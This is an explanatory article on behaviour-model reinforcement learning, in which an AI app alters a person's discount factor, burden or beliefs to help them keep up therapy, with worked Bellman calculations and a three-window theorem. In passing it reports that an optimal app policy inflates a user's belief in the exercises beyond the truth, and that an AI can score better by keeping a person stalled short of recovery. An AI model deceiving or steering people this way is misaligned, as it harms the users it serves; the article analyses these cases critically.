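# Modelling people as reinforcement-learning agents whose decision problem an AI can alter

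## Background: planning, discounting and nudges

Behaviour-model reinforcement learning (BMRL) is a framework for software that helps people get through long, tiring tasks they have set themselves, such as a course of physical therapy, a medication schedule or an online class. Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI that studies how an agent can choose actions over time to collect as much reward as possible. BMRL models both the software and the person as such agents. In the model, the person plans ahead in a decision problem, and the software's prompts and rewards change that problem, for instance by altering how heavily the person discounts the future or how unpleasant the effort feels. A group at Harvard University developed the approach. *Modeling Mobile Health Users as Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2023) outlined it for health apps, and *Reinforcement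 Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) introduced its name and most of its theory.

### The shoulder as a decision problem

Both papers use the same example. Someone with an injured shoulder wants to regain full use of it. A physician has recommended daily exercises and an app guides the person through them, but the person skips them on most days. The exercises are effective and the person sincerely wants to recover, so the puzzle is why they usually don't do them.

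Shin and colleagues model this situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of sequential choice in reinforcement learning. An MDP has five parts. The *states* are the situations the person can be in. Here they are successive levels of joint strength, ending with the healed shoulder, plus a separate state for having quit the programme. The *actions* are to exercise or to skip. The *transition probabilities* are the chances of moving from one state to another after each action. A session may raise the joint by one level or leave it where it was, and a skipped day brings some risk that the person gives up for good. The *rewards* are numbers for how good or bad a moment is for the person. Exercising has a negative reward, which Shin and colleagues call burden, and the healed shoulder has a large positive one. The *discount factor*, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0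 and 1 by which a reward is multiplied for each step it lies in the future.

"Markov" means that what happens next may depend only on the present state and action. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, treat this as a requirement on the modeller, who must include in the state everything about the past that matters for the future. If a painful session on Monday makes Tuesday's harder to face, the state has to record the pain as well as the strength of the joint. The line of progress in the shoulder example doesn't record pain, so two people with equally strong joints and the same message on their screens are in the same state, however miserable one of them has been.

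In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto also count anything an agent cannot change at will as part of its environment. A person's muscles and skeleton therefore belong to the environment, and so does reward, even though the body computes it. The person with the bad shoulder can choose whether to exercise but not how much exercising hurts. Knowing how the environment works does not remove this limit, just as someone may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it. BMRL starts from the possibility that an app can change some parts of this environment that the person cannot.

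### How discounting changes a choice

Both papers use exponential discounting, which multiplies the value of a reward *t* steps away by γᵗ. Suppose that one session today takes the person 1 unit of effort and brings a reward of 10 three steps later. With γ = 0.8, the reward is worth 0.8³ × 10 = 5.12 today, which is more than the effort, so the session is worth doing. With γ = 0.4, the reward is worth 0.4³ × 10 = 0.64, so the session is not worth doing. Only γ differs between the two cases, and the choice changes at a γ of about 0.46.

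A discount factor γ gives an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead still matter substantially to the agent. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026), a simulation study of once-daily treatment recommendations, pairs discount factors of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 with horizons of 2, 5 and 10 days. That discount factor belongs to the software that plans the treatment, and choosing its value is a clinical decision. In BMRL the software also has its own discount factor, but the shoulder calculation concerns the person's, which clinicians cannot set.

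A discount factor is also hard to interpret without knowing how long a step is. Shin and colleagues give their "farsighted" user a γ of 0.9. If a step is a day, that user values a reward six weeks away at about 1 percent of its full value, which makes them much less farsighted than someone who finishes a six-week programme. The values in these papers are settings for short artificial problems, not measurements of how patients weigh days and weeks.

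Under exponential discounting, every extra step of delay shrinks a reward by the same proportion, so the passing of time alone never reverses a preference between two rewards with fixed dates. This fits the shoulder case rather badly. People who sincerely intend each evening to start the next morning, and then don't, look more like hyperbolic discounters, who devalue rewards most steeply over short delays. Nofshin and colleagues leave hyperbolic discounting to future work.

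### Policy, value and the Bellman equation

Therapy takes many sessions, so the person needs a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to every state. The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected sum of discounted rewards from that state onwards. An optimal policy gives every state the highest value it can have. *Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that a standard MDP always has at least one optimal policy that involves no randomness. In the shoulder problem, the best plan can therefore be written as a list of the states in which to exercise and the states in which to skip.

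The Bellman equation makes it possible to find the list. It ties the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ × Σ p(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]

Here V(s) is the optimal value of state s, r(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in that state, and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The sum runs over all possible next states. The value of a state is therefore the immediate reward from its best action plus the expected discounted value of the next state.

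Suppose for simplicity that each session has a reward of −1 and always succeeds, that the healed shoulder is worth 10, and that skipping has a reward of 0 and changes nothing. We can then calculate the value of exercising by working backwards from the goal. With one session to go, exercising is worth −1 + 10γ. With two to go, it is worth −1 plus γ times that result, and so on. Wherever this value is negative, the person does better to skip, and the state is worth zero.

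| Sessions still to do | Value at γ = 0.8 | Value at γ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.00 (exercise) | 3.00 (exercise) |
| 2 | 4.60 (exercise) | 0.20 (exercise) |
| 3 | 2.68 (exercise) | 0 (skip) |

At γ = 0.4, exercising with two sessions left is worth 0.2, just enough for the person to finish the course. With three left, it is worth −1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = −0.92, so the person never begins and the shoulder doesn't improve, even though every calculation in the table is correct.

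### A planner, not a learner

Calling a person a reinforcement-learning agent can mean two things. The more familiar meaning is that the person learns by trial and error. *Bridging the Gap Between Theoretical and Practical Reinforcement Learning in Undergraduate Education* (2025) uses the common example of a child learning to ride a bicycle, for whom staying upright is a reward and falling is a penalty. Much of the research on the brain is about this kind of learning, including work Shin and colleagues cite on the firing of dopamine-releasing neurons.

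Alternatively, the person may already have the whole MDP in mind and solve it. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that once an agent knows how its environment works, the learning problem becomes a planning problem, which methods based on the Bellman equations can solve without trying any actions. The backward calculation in the table is a small example of such planning.

BMRL models the person as a planner. Nofshin and colleagues assume that at each step the person subconsciously knows their own MDP, works out the optimal policy and acts on it. The framework's name is a little misleading, since the modelled person does no learning.

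The learner and planner models predict different behaviour. Suppose someone's first few exercise sessions hurt less than they had feared. A learner would lower their estimate of how bad exercising is and would exercise more. A planner already knew how bad it was, so the easy sessions teach them nothing, and only progress along the line or a change in one of the parameters can alter what they do next. If an app raises a planner's discount factor, their policy changes at once, without trial and error. In the basic model, the discount factor then returns to its old value at the next step.

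Nofshin and colleagues model the person as a planner partly for convenience, because the mathematics is harder when two agents both learn and adapt to each other. The choice also lets researchers trace a person's behaviour to a particular parameter, whereas a learner's behaviour would reflect a long history of good and bad days. But it makes the model less realistic, because people do find out from experience what therapy is like. Nofshin and colleagues describe their simple human models as not psychologically verified.

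### Bounded rationality

Bounded rationality usually refers to people who lack the information, time or computing power to find their best option. The person in BMRL always finds the best option under their parameters, but those parameters are bounded. Nofshin and colleagues call a parameter *maladapted* when the best plan under it does not reach the person's stated goal. A discount factor of 0.4 with three sessions to go is one example.

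Other parameters can also keep a person from reaching the goal. In the earlier example of a single session that pays 10 after three steps, one person skips the session because their γ is 0.4. A second has a γ of 0.8 but finds the exercises so painful that they cost 6, which is more than the 5.12 the reward is worth today. A third has the same γ of 0.8 and a cost of only 1, but believes the exercises have a one in ten chance of working, which cuts the 5.12 to about 0.51. All three skip the session, but a message about the distant future would do little for the second person. Shin and colleagues include mistaken beliefs in their model, with the example of a user who puts the chance of progress at 0.1 when it is 0.7. Nofshin and colleagues assume that the person's beliefs are accurate and allow only rewards and discounting to go wrong.

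Nofshin and colleagues argue that someone who knows their own decision problem this well may still need help with it. The knowledge is subconscious, so the person may be unaware of the deficiency, and people who are aware of it may still struggle to change it. As evidence that maladapted parameters exist, the researchers cite studies linking short-sighted discounting to heavy drinking and miscalibrated rewards to unhealthy eating. These links make the account plausible but do not establish that the parameters cause the behaviour.

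Without the stated goal, a person with γ = 0.4 who skips therapy is simply someone who would rather not exercise, and nothing in the model justifies calling the discount factor a fault. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein mentions a similar difficulty in *Misconceptions about nudges* (2018), where he answers critics of behavioural policy. He concedes that people may eat fattening food because they greatly enjoy it, not because they give too little weight to the long term.

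### Nudges and other interventions

Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler made *nudge* a policy term in their 2008 book of that title. They define a nudge as "any aspect of the choice architecture" that predictably alters behaviour "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives". Choice architecture is the way someone arranges and presents a choice. *Putting nudges in perspective* quotes a further part of the definition, which requires a mere nudge to be easy and cheap to avoid. Sunstein's standard examples are reminders, warnings and default rules. He writes that subsidies, taxes and fines are not nudges.

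Much of what a BMRL app might do passes this test. Shin and colleagues suggest graphs that let users see their own progress, and a rewording of the daily choice that explains how skipping will affect the shoulder later. But Nofshin and colleagues also list badges and cash among the ways to make effort feel less burdensome. Cash large enough to matter is a material incentive, so Thaler and Sunstein's definition seems to rule it out. *Should Governments Invest More in Nudging?* (Benartzi, Beshears and colleagues, 2017), which Thaler and Sunstein co-wrote, also treats payments as a separate kind of tool. It compares the impact of nudges per unit of cost with that of tax incentives and other financial inducements. A badge is harder to classify, because it has no material value and forbids nothing, yet in the model it adds to the reward just as cash does.

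The phrase "economic incentives" is part of the difficulty. Mongin and Cozic (2018), in *Rethinking nudge*, point out that if it covers only prices and incomes, electroshock therapy would satisfy the condition. If it covers every mental cost, nobody can check the condition, because such costs are hard to observe. They propose to count changes in a person's beliefs and preferences alongside changes in options and finances. This reading is awkward for BMRL because a discount factor is naturally a feature of someone's preferences. An app that raised it by a large amount would therefore be changing incentives significantly, even if it did so only by sending a message.

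Mongin and Cozic distinguish this minimal-interference sense of nudge from another, in which a nudge reduces the harm that failures of rationality do to people. BMRL seems closer in spirit to the second sense. But in matters of temptation, the failure Mongin and Cozic most readily accept is time inconsistency, which means going back on one's own earlier plan. An exponential discounter doesn't do this, even with a γ as low as 0.4.

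The definition of a nudge remains unsettled. According to Tor (2026), in *A Better Nudge Definition for Behavioral Public Policy*, even Thaler and Sunstein have often departed from their original wording. Tor would define nudges purely by their reliance on behavioural processes. Under that definition, the message about the future would probably count as a nudge, and the cash probably still would not. The BMRL papers use a broader word, *intervention*, which avoids the question. It covers any action of the AI that changes a parameter of the person's MDP, whether it is a reminder, a badge or a payment.

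## The framework: an AI whose actions change the person's decision problem

BMRL joins two Markov decision processes (MDPs). In the human MDP, the person chooses whether to exercise. In the AI MDP, the software chooses interventions, and its environment includes the person. The AI can't do the exercises, so it affects the shoulder only by changing what the person decides.

### The two processes

Nofshin and colleagues write the human MDP as

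M_h = ⟨S_h, A_h, T_h, R_h, γ_h, s_g, s_d⟩

The first five symbols are the person's states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and discount factor. The last two are special states, s_g for the goal and s_d for disengagement. Both are absorbing, meaning that a person who enters one never leaves it. The model therefore assumes that a healed shoulder stays healed and that a person who quits does not come back.

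The AI MDP has the usual five parts:

M_AI = ⟨S_AI, A_AI, T_AI, R_AI, γ_AI⟩

Each AI state is a pair [s_h, a_h] of the person's current state and previous action. The AI's three actions are to raise the person's discount factor, to make the behaviour more rewarding (in practice, less of a burden), and to do nothing. Nofshin and colleagues suggest raising the discount factor through episodic future thinking, an exercise in which people imagine a future event as if it were happening now. An app could run this as a guided activity.

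The mathematics determines only which parameter to change and when. Specialists in the field would decide whether a burden intervention should be a badge, a motivational message or cash. The size of the effect varies from person to person, so each person in the model has their own value of Δ, the amount by which an intervention moves a parameter.

### One time step

In the earlier example, a person with a γ of 0.4 has three sessions to go. Each session gives a reward of −1 and always succeeds, and the healed shoulder gives a reward of 10. One step of BMRL then runs as follows.

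1. The AI observes that the person is three sessions from the goal and skipped yesterday.
2. It intervenes on discounting, and γ rises from 0.4 to 0.8. (The doubling is only for ease of arithmetic.)
3. The person solves the human MDP again with the new γ. Exercising is now worth 2.68 instead of −0.92, so they exercise.
4. The joint gains a level, which leaves two sessions.
5. γ falls back to 0.4.

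With two sessions left, exercising is worth 0.2 even at the old γ, so the person finishes without further help. If they had started with four sessions to go, one intervention would not have been enough, because after the first session they would have been three sessions away with a γ of 0.4 and would have stopped. The AI therefore has to plan ahead, because if it sent a first message without a second, the person would put in a session's effort and still not finish.

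In the third step, the person plans as though the new γ will last. Nofshin and colleagues calculate the response to an intervention by solving a human MDP in which the changed parameter applies at every future step, although it actually reverts at the next one. This also matters when the AI changes a reward. Suppose the AI leaves γ at 0.4 and offers a badge that cuts the burden of a session from 1 to 0.3. Someone who understood that the badge was for today only would value exercising at −0.3 + 0.4 × 0.2 = −0.22, and would skip the session. The modelled person plans as if every remaining session came with a badge, values exercising at about 0.17, and exercises. Part of the badge's effect in the model therefore comes from the person wrongly expecting it at every future session.

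### Why the human model sits inside the AI's

The AI's transition probabilities are a product of two factors:

T_AI([s_h, a_h], a_AI, [s′_h, a′_h]) = π_h(a′_h | s_h, a_AI) × T_h(s_h, a′_h, s′_h)

The first factor is the probability that the person, in state s_h and after intervention a_AI, takes action a′_h. The second is the probability that this action moves them to state s′_h. (The main text of the paper has the previous action a_h in the second factor. An equation in the appendix has the new action there, which fits the order of events above.)

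In the default settings of Shin and colleagues, a session brings progress with probability 0.6, and a skipped day leads to quitting with probability 0.1. If a person is certain to skip without a message, then sending none leaves them with a 10 percent chance of quitting and a 90 percent chance of staying where they are. If a message makes them exercise, they have a 60 percent chance of moving up a level and a 40 percent chance of staying where they are. The message changes the first factor, so the second factor applies to a different action, but the joint and the exercises stay the same.

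The first factor depends on the human MDP because π_h is the person's optimal policy after the AI has changed a parameter. If an AI knew the person's rewards, discount factor and transition probabilities, and how much its interventions change them, it could calculate its own transition probabilities without trying any interventions.

An AI could also do without a human model and use standard reinforcement-learning methods to estimate T_AI, or the value of each intervention, directly from records of what the person did. Nofshin and colleagues object that these methods need too much data and treat the person as a black box. Learning algorithms in robotics take thousands of interactions to reach a reasonable policy, but an app may have only tens or hundreds before the person gives up. The estimates also might not explain why a message works in a certain state, such as whether the person is short-sighted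 or finds the exercises painful.

A human model replaces the table with a few numbers, eleven in the simplest version, however many states there are. Nofshin (2025), in *Human Models for Planning Behavioral Interventions with Reinforcement Learning*, still describes the purpose of small human models as giving the AI enough inductive bias, or built-in assumptions that let it learn from few examples, to adapt quickly to each individual. But an AI with the wrong human model will calculate the wrong transition probabilities.

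### Who knows what, and what the AI is paid for

Nofshin and colleagues divide the knowledge between the two agents very unevenly.

| | Person | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Knows | Own states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and discount factor | Its own states, actions and rewards |
| Does not know | Nothing in the human MDP | The person's rewards and discount factor, and the transition probabilities |
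| Observes | Own states and actions, and the AI's interventions | The person's states and actions, and its own interventions |

The AI only has to infer parts of the human MDP. It is assumed to observe the person's state, but this is a substantial assumption for a phone app that cannot directly measure the strength of a joint.

The AI receives a positive reward when the person reaches the goal and a negative one when the person disengages. It also receives a penalty for every intervention, which discourages messages that would change nothing. The reward does not account for the person's burden, so two routes to the goal that take equally long and need equally many interventions earn the AI the same reward, even if one hurts the person far more.

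The two agents can also disagree about quitting. In the simplest human model, disengaging has positive value for the person, who at least no longer has to do the exercises, but it always leaves the AI worse off. Nofshin and colleagues side with the AI because the person has said they want their shoulder to heal.

Shin and colleagues instead give their app a reward of 1 whenever it observes the person exercising and −1 whenever it doesn't. Interventions carry no penalty, so the app has no reason to withhold them. The reward also has no term for the healed shoulder. The app's observations can be misleading, because someone who intended to exercise may take an urgent phone call instead, and the app then records a skipped day. The model includes a probability for such accidents, but Shin and colleagues set it to zero in their main experiments.

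### Four levers

The earlier model of Shin and colleagues is simpler in some ways, since people in it never lose progress, but it gives the app more parameters to change. It describes the person by the burden of exercising (B), the value of the goal (G), the value of having quit (D), the discount factor (γ), the believed probability that a session brings progress (p) and the chance of quitting on a skipped day (d). The app can change four of these six parameters.

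| Lever | Change | Example from Shin and colleagues | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burden, B | Exercising feels less unpleasant | Implementation intentions, which are specific plans for when and how to act, to make starting easier | None |
| Value of having quit, D | Quitting feels worse | A multi-day "streak" that the person loses by quitting | None |
| Discount factor, γ | The future counts for more | A choice worded to show the later effect on the shoulder of both skipping and exercising | 1 |
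| Believed chance of progress, p | Exercising seems more likely to work | Prompts to monitor progress through graphs and metrics | 1 |

Shin and colleagues say these examples are only for demonstration. They leave out a lever on the goal's value because it would strengthen motivation towards the long-term goal, as the lever on γ does.

### Belief and truth

The fourth lever changes only what the person believes about the exercises. Shin and colleagues therefore distinguish the believed probability, which determines whether the person exercises, from the true probability, which determines what happens to the joint if they do. If someone underrates the exercises, a graph of past gains could correct the error, and they would then exercise for good reasons.

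The same intervention can also push a belief past the truth. In the paper's simulations, the farsighted user correctly believes that the chance of progress is 0.6. When this user is close to the goal, the app's best policy is to raise that belief above 0.6. The app's reward does not favour correcting a mistake over creating one, so a designer who wanted only honest messages would have to add that restriction.

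Nofshin and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the person's beliefs are accurate, so the person plans with the same T_h that governs what happens to the shoulder. Under this assumption, the AI cannot help an underconfident person by correcting their beliefs. Nofshin and colleagues note that interventions on people's perceptions exist and that BMRL could include them, but leave this to future work.

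### Levers that run out

The last column of the table follows from a condition that Shin and colleagues derive. Write δ for the number of levels the person still has to gain. The person exercises if

B × Σ (γp)^k / z^(k+1) + G × γ^(δ−1) p^δ / z^δ > d × D / (1 − γ(1 − d))

where the sum runs over k from 0 to δ − 1, and z = 1 − γ(1 − p). The first term is the discounted burden of the whole remaining course, and z allows for sessions that bring no progress. The second term is the discounted value of the goal. On the right is the value of skipping every day until one quits.

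Now push both γ and p as high as they can go. With γ = 1 and p = 1, z is also 1, and the condition shrinks to

δB + G > D

(The paper has δ + 1 where the derivation gives δ.) With the default settings of B = −1, G = 10 and D = 0, a person ten levels from the goal faces ten sessions with a reward of −1 each, and a reward of 10 for reaching the goal. They gain nothing by starting, even if they no longer discount the future and are certain that every session will work. A higher γ gives more weight to the goal, but also to the effort of all the later sessions.

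Levers on rewards have no such ceiling, because a reward can be any number. If exercising becomes pleasant, B is above zero, and the person will exercise even if it brings them no closer to recovery. If quitting becomes bad enough, the right-hand side of the condition falls below any value the left-hand side might have. Shin and colleagues solved for the app's best policy, which used levers on burden or quitting far from the goal and a lever on γ or p closer to it. The pattern held for five other sampled sets of default values, although with one set the simulated users exercised without any intervention.

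"Unbounded" describes the formula, and in practice an app may have little to offer. In the simplified shoulder example, someone with a γ of 0.4 and ten sessions to go would start only if the healed shoulder were worth about 15,900 instead of 10. The solutions also assumed that every intervention had its greatest possible effect, which for burden means making the exercises enjoyable, so Shin and colleagues asked how strong an intervention would have to be. For an underconfident user near the goal, interventions on burden and quitting had to work at nearly full strength, while an intervention on belief needed about 75 percent of full strength. If nobody knows how well a message will work on a given person, intervening on belief is the safer choice for such a user.

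The ceiling on γ also weakens the reason for leaving out a lever on the value of the goal. Raising either γ or the goal's value makes the goal more attractive, but only γ is capped at 1.

### The simplifying assumptions

The most important assumption is that interventions wear off after one step. Shin and colleagues adopt it because, in mobile health, a message's strongest detectable effect tends to be immediate and brief. It also makes the AI's problem much easier. If a message left the person slightly more farsighted the next day, their γ would drift, and the AI, which never observes γ directly, would have to track it. The current state and previous action would no longer contain everything relevant to the AI's decision, so the AI would face a partially observable MDP. Under the assumption, only progress along the line accumulates, so the basic model cannot represent an AI that gradually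 changes a person's character.

The model also omits habituation, so the hundredth badge works as well as the first. Nofshin and colleagues acknowledge that habituation is well documented in digital interventions. To include it, a modeller would have to add the history of past messages to the AI's state.

The person in BMRL does not learn either. *Learning Nudges for Conditional Cooperation* (2024) instead models people who learn as they contribute to a common good. Each simulated person has an aspiration level. They do not optimise anything, but contribute more in the next round if the payoff from cooperating is above that level and less if it is below. A nudge that raises the payoff in one round therefore changes behaviour in the next, even after the nudge has gone. In BMRL, a nudge can have this lasting effect only through the person's progress towards the goal.

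Finally, the modelled person does not anticipate the AI. They see today's intervention, but the human MDP does not represent what the AI will do next or why. A real user might notice that the app offers cash only after a skipped day and skip a day to collect it, which the modelled person would never do.

As of 2024, these assumptions had not been tested with users. Nofshin (2024), in *Leveraging Interpretable Human Models to Personalize AI interventions for Behavior Change*, describes a flashcard app being developed to test them, where success means meeting a weekly target of study sessions.

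### What earlier work changed instead

Altering someone's MDP to change their behaviour is an older idea than BMRL, but earlier researchers mostly altered rewards. The main precedent is policy teaching. *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) considers an "interested party" who wants an agent to behave differently and can offer it incentives but cannot force it. In the paper's example, parents want a child to come home from school. The child's MDP is a small grid of streets, and its best policy is to walk to the park and stay there. The parents can attach extra rewards, such as money for a snack, to places on the grid. These rewards cannot be negative, and the parents have a limited budget. The child then plans with the old rewards plus the new ones.

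The parents must find the incentives within their budget that produce the route they like best. Zhang and Parkes prove that this problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly as the problem grows. Their program took about 20 seconds with 16 states and four to seven minutes with 20 states.

The parents may also not know how much the child likes the park. In that case, they can start with a guess that would explain the child's present route and offer incentives that should work if the guess is right. If the child does something unexpected, the guess was wrong, and the new behaviour narrows down the next guess. In simulations, the best version of this procedure needed fewer than seven rounds on average.

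Like the person in BMRL, the child in policy teaching plans perfectly and doesn't think about what might be offered in future. But an incentive stays attached to its place on the grid, so the child can plan a whole route around it, whereas an intervention in BMRL lasts for one step. The parents also pursue their own wishes, as does the firm in another of Zhang and Parkes's examples, which wants a consumer to buy something. BMRL's AI is supposed to serve a goal that the person has chosen, but the formalism does not enforce this, since the AI MDP would have the same form if the goal were a purchase instead of a healed shoulder.

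Zhang and Parkes left other ways of changing an environment, such as building a door where there was a wall, to future work. Rabinovich, Dufton and colleagues (2010) took this up in *Cultivating Desired Behaviour*, changing the true transition probabilities but not the rewards. They compare their method to fitting safety wheels to a child's bicycle and gradually raising them. A reward such as candy would make the child try harder but wouldn't make riding easier to learn. The learner in their model is unaware of the teacher and plans at each stage as though present conditions will last forever, much as BMRL's person does with a changed parameter. For the shoulder, the equivalent would be an easier set of exercises, which really would succeed more often, whereas changing the person's beliefs, as Shin and colleagues do, only makes success seem more likely.

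Work on health programmes has also concentrated on rewards. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Multi-Agent Combinatorial Bandits with Nonstationary Rewards* (2025) describes a model by Mintz and colleagues in which a central planner chooses financial incentives for the participants. Nofshin and colleagues cite both this model and Yu and Ho's work on designing environments for biased decision makers as examples of interventions on reward. They also mention a few studies of interventions on states. Behavioural scientists had already devised ways of changing how people discount the future, but according to Nofshin and colleagues, nobody had yet used reinforcement learning to decide when to apply them.

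## Theory: where the AI should intervene, and with which lever

An AI that could predict how a person will respond to each intervention would still have to choose when to intervene. Nofshin and colleagues work this out for the simplest human MDP in the framework, which they call a *chainworld*. Its solution has a formula, so we can calculate by hand where along the chain a person stops exercising and which lever would get them to start again. The formula also leads to a theorem about the form of the AI's best policy, which extends to some people with more complicated decision problems.

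### The chainworld

Nofshin and colleagues give the chainworld the same layout as the shoulder problem, with progress states s_0, s_1, …, s_N (the goal) and a separate disengagement state s_d.

Acting has a negative burden r_b and raises the person one level with probability p_g. Skipping leads to quitting with probability p_d. Unlike in the model of Shin and colleagues, skipping can also lower the person by one level, with probability p_ℓ and a penalty r_ℓ. The person cannot fall below s_0, where the chance of quitting, p_d0, is at least as high as elsewhere. Reaching the goal brings a positive reward r_g and quitting brings a positive reward r_d, and the person receives either one only once.

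The discount factor γ and the sizes of the two levers, Δ_γ and Δ_b, complete the model's eleven parameters.

### What pursuing the goal is worth

Suppose the person acts at every step until they reach the goal. After a failed session they are in the same state and try again, so the value of pursuit at s_n appears on both sides of the Bellman equation:

V_g(s_n) = r_b + γ × [ p_g × V_g(s_(n+1)) + (1 − p_g) × V_g(s_n) ]

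Collecting the terms in V_g(s_n) gives

V_g(s_n) = [ r_b + γ p_g V_g(s_(n+1)) ] / z, where z = 1 − γ(1 − p_g)

At the goal itself the value is r_g. Working backwards from there, one level at a time, produces the general formula:

V_g(s_n) = r_g × q^(N−n) + r_b × (1 − q^(N−n)) / (1 − γ), where q = γ p_g / z

The number q is the average discount over the time it takes to gain one level. If every session succeeds, q equals γ. If γ is 0.5 and only 60 percent of sessions succeed, q is 0.375, so unreliable progress lowers the goal's value much as impatience does.

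Like the condition from Shin and colleagues, the formula adds the goal's discounted reward to the burden of the remaining sessions. In the burden term, r_b / (1 − γ) is the value of exercising forever, and the factor 1 − q^(N−n) removes the part that would come after the goal.

### What giving up is worth

A person who skips every day will eventually quit. At s_0 the value of this is

V_d(s_0) = γ p_d0 r_d / (1 − γ(1 − p_d0))

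which is the reward for quitting, discounted for the time until it happens. Higher up the line, the person may also slide back before they quit. The formula that Nofshin and colleagues derive for this case can be rearranged as a weighted average:

V_d(s_n) = w^n × V_d(s_0) + (1 − w^n) × K

where w = γ p_ℓ / (1 − γ(1 − p_d − p_ℓ)) and K = (γ p_d r_d + p_ℓ r_ℓ) / (1 − γ(1 − p_d)). K is the value of skipping forever on a line so long that the person never reaches the bottom. The higher they start, the closer the value of giving up is to K.

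The person's best policy is to compare V_g with V_d in each state and follow the larger. Nofshin and colleagues state without proof that the result of the comparison changes at most once along the line, so someone who acts at one level also acts at every level above it. This follows from the formulas because the value of pursuit rises with every level gained, while the value of giving up never does. K cannot exceed V_d(s_0) when quitting is at least as likely at the bottom as elsewhere and losing a level is unpleasant.

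We can therefore describe a person's whole policy with one number, the *human threshold* t. The person skips in every state up to s_t and acts in every state beyond it.

### A worked example

One example is a line with the goal at s_5, a goal reward of 10 and a burden of −1. Every session succeeds, and the person never loses progress by skipping. Each day they skip, they have a 0.1 chance of quitting, which gives a reward of 1. Their γ is 0.5.

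The table compares no intervention, an intervention that raises γ to 0.8, and one that halves the burden. Because nobody loses progress here, giving up has the same value in every state.

| State | Sessions to go | No intervention | γ raised to 0.8 | Burden halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s_4 | 1 | 4.00 (act) | 7.00 (act) | 4.50 (act) |
| s_3 | 2 | 1.00 (act) | 4.60 (act) | 1.75 (act) |
| s_2 | 3 | −0.50 (skip) | 2.68 (act) | 0.38 (act) |
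| s_1 | 4 | −1.25 (skip) | 1.14 (act) | −0.31 (skip) |
| s_0 | 5 | −1.63 (skip) | −0.08 (skip) | −0.66 (skip) |
| Value of giving up | | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.09 |

Without help, the person acts only at s_3 and s_4, so their threshold is 2. Raising γ lowers the threshold to 0, and halving the burden lowers it to 1. Raising γ also triples the value of giving up, because a more patient person gives more weight to the reward for quitting, but it raises the value of pursuit by much more.

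If the penalty for intervening is small, the AI's best policy follows from the table. At s_0 it does nothing, because neither lever would make the person act. At s_1 it raises γ, and at s_2 it uses whichever lever carries the smaller penalty. From s_3 onwards it does nothing, because the person will finish unaided.

In this example, raising γ can get the person to act farther from the goal than reducing the burden can. Shin and colleagues found the opposite order because their burden lever could make exercising enjoyable, whereas this one only halves the burden. Cutting the burden by about 72 percent would make the person act at s_1, and cutting it by about 89 percent would make them act even at s_0. Raising γ to about 0.83 instead of 0.8 would also make them act at s_0.

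The best policy also differs greatly between people. Nofshin and colleagues compare two very short-sighted people, both with a γ of 0.1, on a line of the same length. The AI can help the first, who has a burden of −2, only at the last level before the goal, and only by raising γ. The second, who has a burden of −0.3, responds to the burden lever from s_0 onwards, responds to either lever at s_2 and s_3, and needs no help at s_4. If the burden lever is the same size here as in their simulations (0.4), it makes exercising slightly pleasant for the second person, which would explain why it works at any distance.

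### The three-window theorem

Nofshin and colleagues prove that the AI's best policy divides the states of a chainworld into three consecutive windows. The AI does nothing in the states farthest from the goal, either because it cannot help or because the penalty for helping would be too large. It intervenes in the middle states. It does nothing in the states nearest the goal because the person acts anyway. Any window may be empty.

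To state this exactly, write t_0 for the person's threshold without an intervention, and t_min for the lowest threshold that any of the AI's actions can produce. In the example these are 2 and 0. There is also an *AI threshold*, t_AI, which is the last state in which the AI earns at least as much by letting the person quit as by paying for the interventions they would need. The AI then intervenes at s_n exactly when

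max(t_min, t_AI) < n ≤ t_0

and it uses the cheapest lever that works in that state. The AI's state also includes the person's previous action, but this makes no difference to the best choice, because neither the person nor the effect of a message depends on what happened yesterday.

The proof is short when n is at most t_min or above t_0. In both ranges, no message changes what the person does, so sending one only adds a penalty. Above t_0, the person acts with or without a message.

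In between, an AI that stops sending messages before the person has passed t_0 has wasted the ones it sent, so it must choose between helping at every step until the person can finish alone and not helping at all. Helping becomes more valuable with each level, because the goal is closer and fewer messages are needed. When skipping never loses progress, letting the person quit is worth the same to the AI at every level. The two values therefore cross at most once, and t_AI is the level where they cross.

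The paper's simulations use values that make t_AI irrelevant. The AI receives 1 when the person reaches the goal, and loses 50 when they quit, 1 for each intervention and 0.5 for every other step. Its own discount factor is 0.99. For the person at s_1 in the example, doing nothing is worth about −50 to the AI, and helping them to the goal is worth about −2. The penalty for an intervention would have to rise from 1 to about 25 before the AI did better by letting them quit, or to about 50 for a person at s_2, who needs only one intervention. With a penalty of 30, the AI would help someone at s_2 but not someone at s_1, although it could get both to the goal.

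(The formula for the value of helping in the appendix is slightly wrong. It charges the AI for a message at every remaining level, including those where the person needs none. With a penalty of 30 it would rule out helping at s_2.)

### A third option for the AI

The argument is weaker when skipping can lose progress. Nofshin and colleagues reason that the AI must steer the person towards either the goal or disengagement, because an episode must end in one of them. But the AI can sometimes do better by keeping the person partway along the line.

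Suppose a person at s_1 needs twenty interventions before they can finish alone. Each time they skip, they have a 10 percent chance of losing a level, but they can quit only at s_0, where no lever works. The AI has the same rewards as before, except for the 0.5 penalty for uneventful steps, which isn't part of the general framework. Helping the person all the way is then worth about −17 to the AI, and never helping is worth about −45. The AI could also send a message whenever the person is at s_1 and do nothing when they are at s_2. This plan is worth about −10, which is better than either plan in the proof, but the person never recovers.

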